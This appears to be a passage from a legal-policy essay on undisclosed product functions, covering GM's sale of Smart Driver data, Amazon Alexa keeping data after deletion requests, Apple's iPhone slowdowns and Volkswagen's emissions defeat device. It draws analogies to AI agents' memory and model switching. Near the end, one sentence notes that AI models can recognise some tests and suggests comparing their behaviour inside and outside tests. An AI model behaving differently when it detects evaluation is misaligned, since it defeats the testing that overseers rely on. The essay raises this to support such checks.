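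The *New York Times* revealed the sales to the agencies on March 11, 2024, and GM ended them on March 20. In April GM announced it was discontinuing Smart Driver but did not mention that it had kept sending Smart Driver data to Jacobs until April 5.

### What a buyer would have believed

GM tried to enrol customers while they were still at the dealership, using three screens.

On the first screen, the buyer had to accept OnStar's terms and GM's privacy statement. If she tried to decline, a message warned that she would lose all services, including automatic crash response. Under the 2018 privacy statement, GM might share data with providers of usage-based insurance (which sets premiums by how someone drives) if she had chosen their service or authorised them to ask for the data. A buyer who read this would reasonably have believed that GM would send nothing to insurers unless she requested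 it.

The second screen offered "One-click" enrolment in both Smart Driver and notifications about problems such as low tyre pressure, with a single "I Accept" button for both. According to the text quoted in the FTC's complaint, Smart Driver would provide "insights on your driving behavior". GM listed the data it would use, including routes, late-night driving and seat belt status, but did not mention that anyone else would receive it. A buyer who read the screen carefully would have thought GM was collecting a lot of data to coach her, while one in a hurry would have thought she was signing up only for maintenance alerts, especially if the dealer followed GM's script, which presented Smart Driver as one of several notifications about the "vehicle's health".

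The third screen, a summary, listed the notifications but not Smart Driver, so a buyer who took a printout home would not have learned from it that she had enrolled.

Smart Driver resembled a game in the app. Drivers earned badges and kept up "streaks" of good driving, and they would have expected to lose a badge after a bad week. GM told them that it collected the data "in order to provide you with your driving activity information" and that the feature was not meant to assess whether they obeyed driving laws.

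When Texas sued GM in August 2024, it made the more serious allegation that dealers led buyers to believe enrolment was mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Sues GM for Allegedly Violating Drivers' Privacy* (2024). The FTC did not allege this, though the warning about crash response would also have pushed buyers towards enrolling.

A GM customer who read everything would have learned a good deal about what GM recorded, but not that LexisNexis was buying it.

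### The FTC's two charges

The FTC charged GM with deception for presenting Smart Driver as a tool for drivers' own use without saying that it sold their data to the reporting agencies. GM's description was a half-truth, like Vizio's description of "Smart Interactivity". The deception charge covers only Smart Driver. For the constant location tracking, the FTC relied on its other charge, that GM had unfairly collected and sold sensitive data without affirmative express consent.

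The FTC had much better evidence of injury than in the Vizio case, because some drivers had lost their insurance or paid more for it. One driver told GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

GM could have replied that accurate driving data makes insurance fairer, since careful drivers no longer subsidise reckless ones. Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for the consumer data industry, made a related argument when they asked the FTC to drop its ban on sharing data with reporting agencies, which they thought would harm consumers and limit competition in usage-based insurance. In its letters to commenters, the FTC (2026) answered that drivers could still send their data directly to an insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. This is a good answer for drivers who want a discount, but a less complete one for insurers, who would also like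 data on risky drivers who are unlikely to volunteer it. That gives insurers a reason to ask for the data openly, but it does not justify collecting it through a driving game.

### What GM may no longer do

The FTC proposed the order in January 2025, in the last days of Lina Khan's term as chair, and announced the final version on January 14, 2026. By then Andrew Ferguson, who missed the first vote, was chairman. His Commission had set aside the Rytr order a month earlier, but it approved this one unchanged. That is fairly good evidence that appointees of both parties accept the position behind the order.

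For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to a consumer reporting agency, even if the driver agrees. The rest of the FTC's order lasts for 20 years. GM must:

- get affirmative express consent before it collects, uses or discloses the data, with a separate request for each unrelated feature;
- publish a schedule of why it keeps each type of data and when it will delete it;
- let customers request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it;
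- let drivers turn off location tracking, if the car has the necessary technology;
- let people who decline or leave OnStar turn off nearly all remote collection.

Under the order, GM can no longer use a single button to sign drivers up for both Smart Driver and tyre alerts. It must also name the companies that receive the data, or list the categories of recipients with a link to their current names. It may not make a product worse to punish someone for refusing, unless the product technically needs the data. The Vizio order does not include this last rule.

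GM does not need consent to help emergency responders, answer a driver's request, respond to a safety alert from the car, comply with the law, carry out recalls or diagnose faults. It also does not need consent for research to improve or develop "products, services, or technology". The research exception is very broad because GM is always developing products, but it excludes marketing, and GM may give outsiders only data that cannot reasonably identify anyone. Removing a name or vehicle number may not meet that standard. The FTC's complaint quotes a car industry group that includes GM as noting that four random points in time and space can identify a person with 95% accuracy.

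One commenter, Steve Banton, asked the FTC to make GM log its use of the safety and security exception and to require outside audits with public results. The FTC defended the exceptions on safety grounds and pointed to the compliance report that GM must write about itself. It did not explain why it left out the audits. Lenovo and Vizio had to hire outside assessors, so the GM order is weaker than theirs in this respect.

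It is somewhat stronger on data that GM has already sold. GM must ask the buyers to delete the data, and it may not supply more data to a buyer until the buyer confirms that it received the request, which the buyer can do without deleting anything.

The order imposes no fine. The FTC told another commenter that the *AMG* decision prevented it from obtaining money for drivers. GM could pay up to $51,744 for each violation of the order, at the rate in force when the FTC proposed it. The order does not bind the dealers who took buyers through the screens, so they do not risk these penalties.

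According to Insurance Journal (2025), GM said its commitments went "above and beyond existing law". That fairly describes the five-year ban, but the FTC imposed it because of what it alleged GM had already done.

### California's case on purpose and necessity

Section 5 has no rule on how long a company may keep data or what else it may do with them. California's Consumer Privacy Act has had two such rules since 2023. Under purpose limitation, a business may use personal information only for its original purpose in collecting it, or for another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Under data minimisation, it may keep, use and share only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to a permitted purpose.

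The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that GM broke both rules. Drivers had supplied the data to get directions, emergency help or driving tips, and GM sold them to help insurers set premiums. The state described three failures of data minimisation:

- GM appeared to have kept all its driving data since 2016, long after OnStar needed them.
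- GM sold LexisNexis the places where people parked, which could include clinics and houses of worship, although LexisNexis did not use locations in its driver ratings.
- GM sold Californians' driving records for a rating product that insurers could not lawfully use in California.

Verisk's contract had barred GM from sending precise locations. When the state asked why GM sent them to LexisNexis, GM said only that the contracts required it.

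The state also alleged deception. In its California privacy notice, GM denied selling data on driving behaviour or location. Customers could use GM's website to opt out of data sales, but opting out did not affect what GM sent to the two agencies. When California's privacy regulator asked about connected cars in late 2023, GM did not mention the sales.

California law bars insurers from using driving data to set premiums, so the state found that no Californian had paid more because of GM. California still obtained $12.75 million in penalties, while the FTC obtained nothing for drivers elsewhere whose premiums had risen. The state's privacy law sets a penalty for each violation and does not require proof of injury. Such a law is far more useful than Section 5 against a hidden use that is intrusive but costs nobody money.

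The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) announced the settlement on May 8 as the largest penalty under the Act and the "first data minimization case". However, half of the money counts as penalties under a separate unfair competition law. DLA Piper's *California's GM Settlement* (2026) calls the claim about data minimization "worth examining carefully", because regulators have often stated the principle but rarely enforced it. The claim is accurate if it means the first lawsuit to enforce this part of California's Act. The FTC had already ordered GM to collect no more data than reasonably necessary, but had not charged it with collecting too much.

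A judge approved the settlement on May 12. The Napa County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) records that GM admitted nothing and that the court heard no evidence. No court has therefore decided what data minimisation required of GM, or whether federal law on credit reporting, which regulates companies that supply credit reporting agencies, overrides the state's rules. California had argued that federal law does not override them.

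The judgment requires GM to delete its old driving data within 180 days of receiving notice, with exceptions for lawsuits, legal duties, warranties, safety and product development. GM may ask customers for permission to keep their data, but it must delete the data of anyone who does not reply within 30 days. The FTC's order imposes nearly the same duty with an earlier deadline, in July 2026, so California mainly gained the power to enforce deletion itself. The state's five-year ban on sales to reporting agencies is weaker than the FTC's because it applies only "absent CONSENT".

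The privacy programme also requires GM to assess in writing whether its disclosures of driving data comply with the law, and to repeat the assessment before any material change. GM must send the state four reports explaining how each notice meets the rules, for example by quoting the relevant sentence and describing how a customer will see it. It must instruct dealers to let customers read the notices themselves.

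More paperwork may not help. GM's policy had required purpose limits, data minimisation and risk assessments since 2019, yet GM could not produce an assessment of its decision to sell to LexisNexis and Verisk. It did have assessments of the three-second tracking, which according to the FTC listed "data monetization" as the main purpose. The new reports are an improvement because people outside GM will read them, but GM's privacy officer approves them and no independent assessor checks them.

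### Comparing the penalties with the revenue

GM probably paid California several times what it had earned from selling Californians' data to LexisNexis and Verisk. The state put GM's revenue from the two companies at about $20 million nationwide. California's penalty was nearly two thirds of that, although only hundreds of thousands of the drivers were Californians. This comparison leaves out whatever Wejo and Jacobs paid.

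On October 29, 2026, attorneys general from other states announced that GM would pay a further $220 million over the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers (Law360, *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*). "People bought a car, not a tracking device," said Oregon's attorney general (Constantin, 2026, *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*). The money goes to 35 states and Washington, D.C. (Richards, 2026, *GM, OnStar agree to $220M settlement over alleged sale of driver data*). The settlement also limits what data GM can collect (Money Talks News, 2026, *GM Agrees to $220M Settlement to Resolve Lawsuit over Data Selling*).

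The $220 million comes to about $21 per driver, compared with Vizio's 20 cents per television. California's penalty brings the total GM owes the states to $232.75 million, more than eleven times its reported revenue from the two agencies. Penalties of that size could deter a competitor, though the FTC's order alone probably would not.

Several states had also sued under their own consumer protection laws. Arkansas filed in February 2025 and estimated that GM had collected data from more than 100,000 residents without their consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Sues GM, OnStar Over Unauthorized Driver-Data Sales* (2025). Nebraska followed in July, as its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Mike Hilgers Files Lawsuit Against General Motors*.

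### If the driver had clicked yes

A driver's click on "I Accept" would not have helped GM under either theory, because GM's actual screen did not mention the sales. A better test is a hypothetical screen where GM states in large type that it will sell records of hard braking and speeding to LexisNexis for insurers to use. The driver can refuse without losing anything else, and she clicks yes.

The FTC's theory would then fail, because GM would have hidden nothing about the sale and the driver could have avoided the higher premium by refusing. The FTC's order is consistent with this, since it will let GM resume such sales after five years if drivers expressly consent.

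California's purpose limitation theory would work a little better. The state argued that disclosing the insurance purpose probably would not have been enough, because rating drivers for insurers is too unrelated to a connected-car service. It cited an example from its regulations in which a business collects data for cloud storage and later uses them to develop unrelated facial recognition. But the judgment allows GM to sell driving data to reporting agencies with consent, which suggests that the state would accept specific consent to a new purpose. Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement With GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026) describes the case as illustrating the "practical limits" of relying on notice and consent, a reading that the complaint supports better than the judgment does.

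The data minimisation claim holds up best when the driver has agreed to have her driving rated. LexisNexis did not need to know where she parked to produce a rating, and GM did not need to keep years of old trip records. California could object to both practices despite her consent, just as a regulator can object when a company keeps voice recordings longer than it needs them. Her consent also could not make it lawful for a California insurer to use the rating.

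A company can weaken this protection by describing its purpose broadly. If GM had asked to use the data for "insurance, research and commercial partnerships", it could have argued that data on parking places was necessary. A provider could similarly justify keeping an agent's memory for "personalisation". The FTC's order requires GM to state a "specific" purpose, but the agency told commenters that the order limits collection to what drivers have consented to. A driver who agrees to more therefore gets less protection. California also requires data use to be proportionate, which gives the state grounds to challenge an overly broad purpose, but it has not yet tested that argument in a contested case.

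## Voice recordings kept after deletion requests: Amazon Alexa

California objected that GM had no good reason to keep years of driving data. In 2023, the US government similarly objected to how long Amazon kept children's recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant. It also alleged that Amazon had kept data that parents and other users had asked the company to delete.

### What Alexa stored

When a child asked Amazon's Echo smart speaker a question, Alexa saved both an audio file and a written transcript, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on the FTC's behalf. By default, Amazon kept both forever, even if the family stopped using the speaker. The company used them to answer the question and to train Alexa for other users.

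More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, which included their name, birth date and gender. Amazon linked each child's recordings and transcripts to the profile. It also saved "memories", things a child had told Alexa to remember. Adults who used the Alexa phone app could let it collect their location, for example to get a local weather forecast.

Parents knew that the speaker heard their children's questions. What they didn't know was what happened when they pressed delete.

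### Where the copies survived

If a parent deleted a child's question to Alexa, the "play" button and the written text both disappeared from the parent's screen. But the government alleged that until mid-2019 Amazon erased only the audio, kept the transcript in other data stores, and could still use it to improve its products.

Amazon gave a partial explanation in a 2019 letter, writing that customers "would not want or expect" the deletion of a recording to cancel the task they had requested (Engadget, 2019). This makes sense for a recurring alarm, since someone who deletes the recording still wants the alarm. It doesn't justify keeping the question about snakes, because Alexa had nothing left to do after answering it.

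Amazon kept some location data for longer, in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach, and employees regularly used it to improve Alexa. Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018 and wrongly treated it as fixed that October. It realised its mistake in April 2019 and took corrective action that September. It then found more deletion errors that month, twice in 2020, in February 2021 and in early 2022. The government alleged that Amazon never told the affected users.

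Amazon found these errors itself, which suggests carelessness more than a plan to deceive. But it had little reason to fix them quickly, because it benefited from the leftover data and users could not detect the errors.

Copies also put users at risk from the company's own staff. For about a year, 30,000 Amazon employees could access Alexa users' voice recordings, and roughly half of those employees had no business need to.

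### A promise to adults and a time limit for children

The government brought two deception charges against Amazon, one over voice recordings and one over location data. Both were simpler than the half-truth cases against Sears and Vizio, because Amazon had told users they could delete the data at any time but, in many cases, had not deleted it.

A third charge was unfairness. The government argued that Amazon injured people's privacy by using information they had asked it to delete, and that they could not avoid the injury because they could not check whether the deletion had worked. The argument that people could not avoid the injury is convincing. The claim of injury has the same weakness as the unfairness charge against Vizio, because the complaint does not describe anyone who lost money.

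The deception charges depended on Amazon's promise to delete adults' recordings. The government did not charge Amazon with keeping those recordings forever by default.

Children have stronger protection under the rule that implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. A company must delete a child's information when a parent asks, regardless of what it has promised. Even if no parent asks, it may keep the information only as long as "reasonably necessary" for the purpose for which the information was collected. The government alleged that Amazon broke both requirements and also failed to give parents truthful notice about deletion.

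Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings indefinitely:

- *Answering the child.* The government replied that Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to do this.
- *Letting parents review old recordings.* The government accepted that parents may want to do so, but denied that this required keeping recordings forever.
- *Improving speech recognition.* Children speak differently from adults, so their recordings are valuable for training. The government asserted that Amazon could keep improving Alexa without storing them indefinitely, but did not explain how.

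The government's first answer is plainly right. On the second, Tessa Gorman, the acting US attorney in Seattle, gave a better reply in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. She said some parents might be delighted to keep the recordings, but that should be their choice.

The third dispute is harder because Amazon's engineers might reasonably want older recordings to test whether a new version of Alexa still understands a four-year-old child, even if Amazon could train on recent recordings and then delete them. That could justify keeping a sample for some years but hardly every recording forever, and the complaint did not suggest what shorter period would be lawful.

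Amazon denied breaking the law. It said that it had discussed its approach with the FTC before offering Alexa for children, and that parents could decide how long it kept recordings. In September 2019, two months after the FTC's first formal demand for information, Amazon began letting parents choose automatic deletion after three or 18 months, but it left the default unchanged.

### What Amazon agreed to do

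Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a judge approved the terms on July 19, 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) imposed a $25 million penalty. The children's privacy law made a penalty possible for a first violation. The amount came to roughly $31 per child's profile and equaled about 35 minutes of Amazon's revenue, which exceeded $380 billion a year.

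Under the order, Amazon must:

- find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's personal information within 90 days, unless the parent asks to keep it or the child returns;
- delete recordings, full transcripts and location data when a user asks, and all of a child's personal information when a parent asks;
- explain in its online FAQs, or somewhere similarly prominent, why it keeps voice data and how to delete them;
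- link to a similar explanation when the app asks for permission to use location.

Amazon called the change to child profiles "a small modification", according to Silicon UK's *Amazon To Pay $30m Over Alexa, Ring Privacy Violations*. That seems fair, because a child's profile never becomes inactive if she talks to Alexa at least once every 18 months. Unless her parents change the settings, Amazon could keep all her questions from age four to 12 without breaching this part of the order. The children's rule still applies to those recordings, but the order does not specify the longest Amazon may keep them.

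The settlement notice also gave little information. Amazon had to link to it for six months in the FAQs and on its dashboard for parents. The notice explained the new policy on inactive profiles but did not mention that Amazon had allegedly kept data after deletion requests. A father who had deleted the question about snakes in 2018 would not have learned from the notice that Amazon might have kept the transcript.

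Amazon must run a privacy programme for 20 years, but only for location data. A vice-president must certify each year for ten years that Amazon is complying, and no outside assessor checks its work. These certifications are weak evidence that deletion works at a company that had already marked one deletion error as fixed when it wasn't.

### The deletion promise in a private lawsuit

Alexa users had also sued Amazon, and Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled on most of their claims in March 2026. In his *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had broken its deletion promise and that the promise was misleading about transcripts. He still dismissed the claim under Washington state's consumer protection law because none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to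 delete anything.

The state law would also have required a private plaintiff to prove an injury to their business or property, and it is hard to put a dollar value on a transcript kept after a deletion request. The FTC does not have to prove that kind of loss in a deception case, so regulators are much better placed than users to enforce a promise to delete.

Lasnik was also more lenient about disclosure than the FTC had been with Sears. He accepted that Amazon's FAQs could supply details missing from the registration screens because the FAQs were easy to find and clearly written, even though customers did not have to read them. The facts differ because Sears had described its tracking misleadingly in an email, while Lasnik found nothing misleading on Amazon's screens. But his ruling came in a contested case, and the Sears case ended in a settlement. A provider that explains an agent's memory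 only in its FAQs could cite his ruling.

The surviving wiretap claims concern "false wakes", when Alexa mistakes another sound for its wake word and records a conversation not meant for it. The plaintiffs cited evidence of one to three false wakes per device each month. Amazon argued that its terms bound everyone who used a customer's device, but Lasnik refused to apply them to Lorlie Tesoriero, whose husband had apparently bought and set up the speaker. She can pursue her state claim over recordings made before she sued in 2021. Lasnik reasoned that after that she knew about false wakes and consented to the risk by continuing to live with the device.

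The judge dismissed the claim of another plaintiff, Michael McNealy, who had bought an Alexa device with his wife and authorised her to register it for them both. The Vizio order left open whether one person can agree for a household. The answer may therefore depend on what the others have authorised.

### Copies, summaries and trained models

A company can easily delete a file if it knows where the file is, but once other systems have copied it, the company needs a record of every copy and a way to send the deletion request to each system that holds one. After the Alexa case, the FTC advised companies to also remove files from back-ups and separate databases. Amazon's attempted fixes failed for four years, which suggests how difficult this can be even for a company with many engineers.

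Summaries are harder to trace because they may not contain any of the original words. If the dentist's patient deletes the chat in which she asked her agent to move the appointment, the agent's note about gum disease may remain if the agent stored it separately. Under the Alexa order, an adult's voice data include audio and "full-text transcripts", so a short note inferred from a conversation would probably fall outside the duty to delete. The order protects children better because their personal information includes other information about them that Amazon collects online and links to an identifier.

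A recording is also hard to remove from a speech recognition model that was trained on it. Training makes small adjustments to a very large number of the model's internal values, and each recording may affect many of them. The model usually has no separate file for the girl's question that an engineer could delete. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her recording, but doing so after every deletion request would be very expensive.

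After Amazon processes a deletion, the order bars it from using the data to create or improve any "Data Product", a term that covers models, inferences and other tools. Amazon may keep using products it created earlier. The clause mistakenly cites the order's sections on notices instead of those on deletion requests, but the FTC reads it as applying to deletion requests, which is clearly what the parties meant.

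This rule is sensible when a company deletes promptly, because one father's request should not force Amazon to discard a model lawfully trained with thousands of children's recordings. But the cut-off is when Amazon processes the deletion, not when the user asks for it, so the rule works badly if the company delays. Amazon allegedly kept using transcripts after parents asked it to delete the recordings, and the order lets it keep any improvements it made in the meantime.

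The government went further in another case announced the same day, in which Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, agreed to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed (Fortune, 2023). A similar term in the Alexa order could have covered models trained on data kept after a deletion request. Separating those models from the rest of Alexa might have been difficult, but the government could at least have required Amazon to try. In announcing the Alexa settlement, the FTC said Amazon would be "prohibited from using such data to train its algorithms", but the prohibition applies only to future training.

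### Alexa's recording settings since 2025

Owners of three Echo models could previously have their speech processed on the device instead of sending the audio to Amazon, according to The Washington Times (2025). Amazon withdrew this option on March 28, 2025. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reported Amazon's explanation that new generative AI features rely on the processing power of its servers.

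Amazon moved the affected owners to the "Don't save recordings" setting, under which it deletes the audio after processing. Owners who could previously stop Amazon from receiving a recording now have to trust it to delete the recording. The setting also disables personalisation features, according to The Conversation (2025).

Text can outlast the audio even under the new setting. Amazon explains in an undated help page, *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*, that it keeps chat transcripts and typed requests until they have been inactive for 30 days, so a conversation that a user keeps returning to might be kept much longer than a month. This is still an improvement on what the government alleged about 2019, because Amazon now discloses that it keeps the text, and users can delete it themselves.

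Deleting recordings by voice has become harder. When Amazon settled in 2023, it cited the command "Alexa, delete what I just said" as one of the controls it offered. According to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, the command does not work with Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, so users must go to the privacy settings. It does not work on children's devices either, but Amazon has a better reason for that restriction, since a child could otherwise erase recordings that a parent wanted to check.

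In October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced two new Bee devices, a wearable and a phone attachment, that turn the owner's conversations into summaries and reminders. Amazon describes Bee as private because it processes audio in real time and then deletes it. But if a friend tells the owner that she is pregnant, a reminder to buy a baby present could remain after the audio is deleted, and the owner can connect Bee to Amazon's shop for personalised shopping. The Alexa order would probably not require Amazon to delete that reminder, even if the friend asked.

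## Undisclosed changes to how a product performs: iPhone slowdowns and diesel defeat devices

Some hidden functions change how a product performs rather than collect data. In early 2017 Apple released an update that slowed iPhones with worn batteries, and it did not warn their owners. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that held down pollution during official tests and let it rise on the road. The complaint against Apple was that it should have told its customers about the slowdown. Volkswagen also misled its customers, but it had broken a second duty, which was to describe its software to the government before selling the cars.

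### Why a worn battery made a phone slower

A phone's processor draws a burst of power for demanding tasks, such as opening the camera. Apple explained that ageing lithium-ion batteries are less able to supply these bursts, especially in the cold or at a low charge, and that the phone may then shut down without warning, according to AppleInsider's *Italy fines Apple $11.4M over iPhone battery slowdown controversy*.

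Apple's own software may have made the shutdowns more common. From September 2016, the company repeatedly urged iPhone 6 and 6s owners to install iOS 10, which was optimised for the iPhone 7 and used more energy, according to *Apple and Samsung fined for software updates that have caused serious troubles* (2018), an announcement by Italy's competition authority, AGCM.

A later update, iOS 10.2.1, limited the processor's peak power demand to what the battery could deliver. A phone that might have shut down in the middle of a call now stayed on, but apps could take longer to open.

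Many owners had long suspected Apple of slowing old phones to sell new ones, but they had no proof. In December 2017, one of them reported on Reddit that replacing the battery had made his iPhone 6s much faster. John Poole, whose company makes the speed test Geekbench, then compared the scores that owners of the same model had uploaded. Scores under iOS 10.2 clustered around one value, as they should for identical phones, but scores under iOS 10.2.1 also formed clusters at lower speeds, which suggested that the software was slowing some phones.

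Apple confirmed the slowdown within days. It denied ever intentionally shortening a product's life and said it had slowed the phones to prevent shutdowns, according to Dawn's *Apple, Samsung fined millions by Italy for 'planned obsolescence' of phones*. It later apologised and cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29. Since 2018, owners have been able to check the battery's condition and turn off the slowdown (WRVO, 2020).

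### From planned obsolescence to omission

Italy's competition authority acted first. In October 2018, it imposed two €5 million fines on Apple, each the largest the law allowed, under the Consumer Code, which bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices. The first fine was for pressing people to install updates without telling them about the shutdowns or the slowdown, and without giving them an effective way to restore their phones. The second was for not explaining how long batteries last and how to maintain or replace them. Apple also had to post a notice on its Italian website with a link to the decision.

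Samsung was fined €5 million in a parallel case. It had urged owners of its Note 4 phone to install software designed for a newer model, then charged high prices for out-of-warranty repairs when the update caused malfunctions.

In France, the group Halt Planned Obsolescence filed a complaint, and prosecutors opened an inquiry in January 2018, according to DW's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020). In February 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million in a criminal settlement with the consumer protection agency, and the Paris prosecutor approved it. iClarified's *France Fines Apple 25 Million Euro for Secretly Slowing Down iPhones* (2020) reprints the agency's statement. Apple also had to display a notice on its French website for a month.

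When they announced their findings, neither the Italian nor the French regulator accused Apple of slowing phones to sell new ones, although both investigations began with that suspicion. When Italy's regulator opened its case, it alleged a "general commercial policy" of exploiting weak components to make people replace their phones, according to AGCM's *Proceedings initiated against Samsung and Apple for smartphone software updates*. When it announced the fines, it said that the updates had sped up replacement, but not that Apple had intended this. The French inquiry found "deceptive marketing practises by omission", as quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *Apple fined in France over iPhone-slowing software* (2020). A regulator can prove an omission by reading the update notes, but to prove a plan to wear out phones, it would need evidence of what Apple's managers intended, and Apple had a plausible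 innocent explanation.

In the United States, Apple settled with 33 states and the District of Columbia in November 2020 for $113 million. The states relied on their own consumer protection laws. They alleged that Apple had discovered the shutdowns and concealed them instead of telling customers or replacing batteries, according to Arizona Attorney General's *Arizona will receive more than $5 million in settlement*. Apple expressly denied any wrongdoing in the Arizona Attorney General's *Consent Judgment* (2020). For three years it had to:

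- keep a prominent web page explaining batteries, shutdowns and the slowing;
- say clearly in an update's installation notes if the update would materially change the effect of the slowing;
- show the battery's condition in the phone's settings and suggest a repair once it was badly worn;
- make sure that shop staff knew this information and passed it on.

These duties ended in November 2023. The second was the most relevant to hidden functions, but it was rather weak. The notice had to be easy to see and understand, but many people install updates without opening the notes. The duty also covered only this one feature, so Apple could have slowed phones for some other reason without breaching the judgment.

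The judgment did not require Apple to ask for consent before slowing phones, and the states were probably right not to insist on it. A television works without tracking its viewers, so Vizio can wait for their consent before it starts. If Apple had to wait, an iPhone owner who ignored the question might have her phone shut down during a call. It makes more sense to leave such a protection on, tell her about it, and let her switch it off.

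### Whether a helpful function needs disclosing

Apple had a respectable reason for slowing the phones, since most people would rather wait a second for an app than have the phone shut down. Phones also make many small adjustments to save power that users don't want to read about. Apple's silence might not have been deceptive under Ohlhausen's fitness-for-use test, because a slower iPhone still makes calls.

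Owners benefited from the slowing, but not from Apple's silence about it. An owner who knows that the battery is slowing her phone can replace it for $79, while one who doesn't will probably decide that the phone is too old and spend several hundred dollars on another. The missing fact was therefore material. Apple's good intentions don't change this, since a company can deceive its customers under Section 5 without meaning to.

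A company can't disclose every adjustment. A reasonable rule would require it to disclose those whose effects users will notice and might respond to differently if they knew the cause. The iPhone slowdown meets both conditions, but most routine power saving does not, because it doesn't lead people to replace their phones.

The same rule would work for AI agents. Suppose the dentist's patient uses an agent whose provider switches it to a smaller model whenever its servers are busy, which may be a sensible way to keep the service running. One afternoon, while using the smaller model, the agent overlooks an earlier appointment that it would normally have found. If the provider tells her about the switch, she can try again in the evening; otherwise she may blame her own instructions or pay for a more expensive subscription.

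### How the engine software recognised a test

Regulators usually measure a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The test follows a published schedule of speeds, accelerations and stops. Because the schedule is fixed, regulators can compare cars, but software can also recognise the test.

A car tested on rollers speeds up and slows down as if it were crossing a city, but nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's engineers took advantage of this. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, found that the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

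If the readings matched a test, the car ran in what the engineers called "dyno mode", with its emission controls working properly. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", which substantially reduced those controls. It could then emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. These gases contribute to smog and asthma attacks.

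Work on the engine began in 2006. Volkswagen's engineers realised that they could not design a diesel that met the new American emissions limits and also attracted enough buyers, so they decided to cheat. IAV, a German engineering firm half owned by Volkswagen, helped to write the software. In its guilty plea, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, IAV admitted that people on the project called the software the "acoustic function" or "cycle beating".

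Around 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and the engineers suspected that too much time in dyno mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it detected a test. They also added the check on the steering wheel's angle to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen sent these changes to existing cars as a software update and told owners that it would improve durability and emissions. This explanation was false, whereas Vizio's explanation of its tracking update had been vague.

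### What the road tests could prove

In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of diesel cars during ordinary driving and found that certain Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the official tests.

This was strong evidence of a problem but did not prove cheating. Hills, traffic, cold weather or a faulty part can also raise a car's emissions. Volkswagen exploited this uncertainty for more than 18 months by giving regulators data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the EPA, tested the cars itself and asked increasingly specific questions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to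 run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

The laboratory test failed to catch the cheating, but its results were still useful afterwards. Without them, the researchers would have known that the cars were dirty but not that they behaved differently during tests. Comparing behaviour inside and outside tests could also be useful for AI models, which can recognise some tests too.

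Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States. It pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The court accepted a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. Volkswagen also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion had addressed the cars on the road and the pollution they had caused. These amounts total about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car.

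The guilty plea also makes this case better evidence than the settlements in the earlier sections. Volkswagen admitted the cheating, so its account of how the software worked is more than a regulator's allegation. Volkswagen's civil settlements are weaker evidence because the claims they resolved remain allegations, except where the company had admitted the facts.

### The duty to list every device

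Volkswagen broke a disclosure rule when it applied for the EPA certificate that every new model needs, long before anyone tested its cars on the road. The application must list each "auxiliary emission control device". Software counts as one, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* defines the term as any element of design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off any part of the emission controls.

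For each device, the manufacturer must state what the device senses and controls, justify it, and explain why it is not a "defeat device". A defeat device weakens the emission controls in normal driving without an accepted excuse. One such excuse is that the engine needs the device to avoid damage. A carmaker may therefore be allowed to weaken the controls briefly to protect the engine, as long as it tells the EPA and justifies doing so. If phones had a similar system, Apple could probably have justified its slowdown on the same ground.

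The 2011 edition of the rules already included the listing duty when Volkswagen was certifying its cars. IAV admitted knowing that Volkswagen could not have obtained its certificates if it had disclosed the software. Volkswagen could therefore either list the software and lose the American market, or omit it and deceive the government. The duty did not stop the company, but it made it hard to argue later that the software was an innocent design choice.

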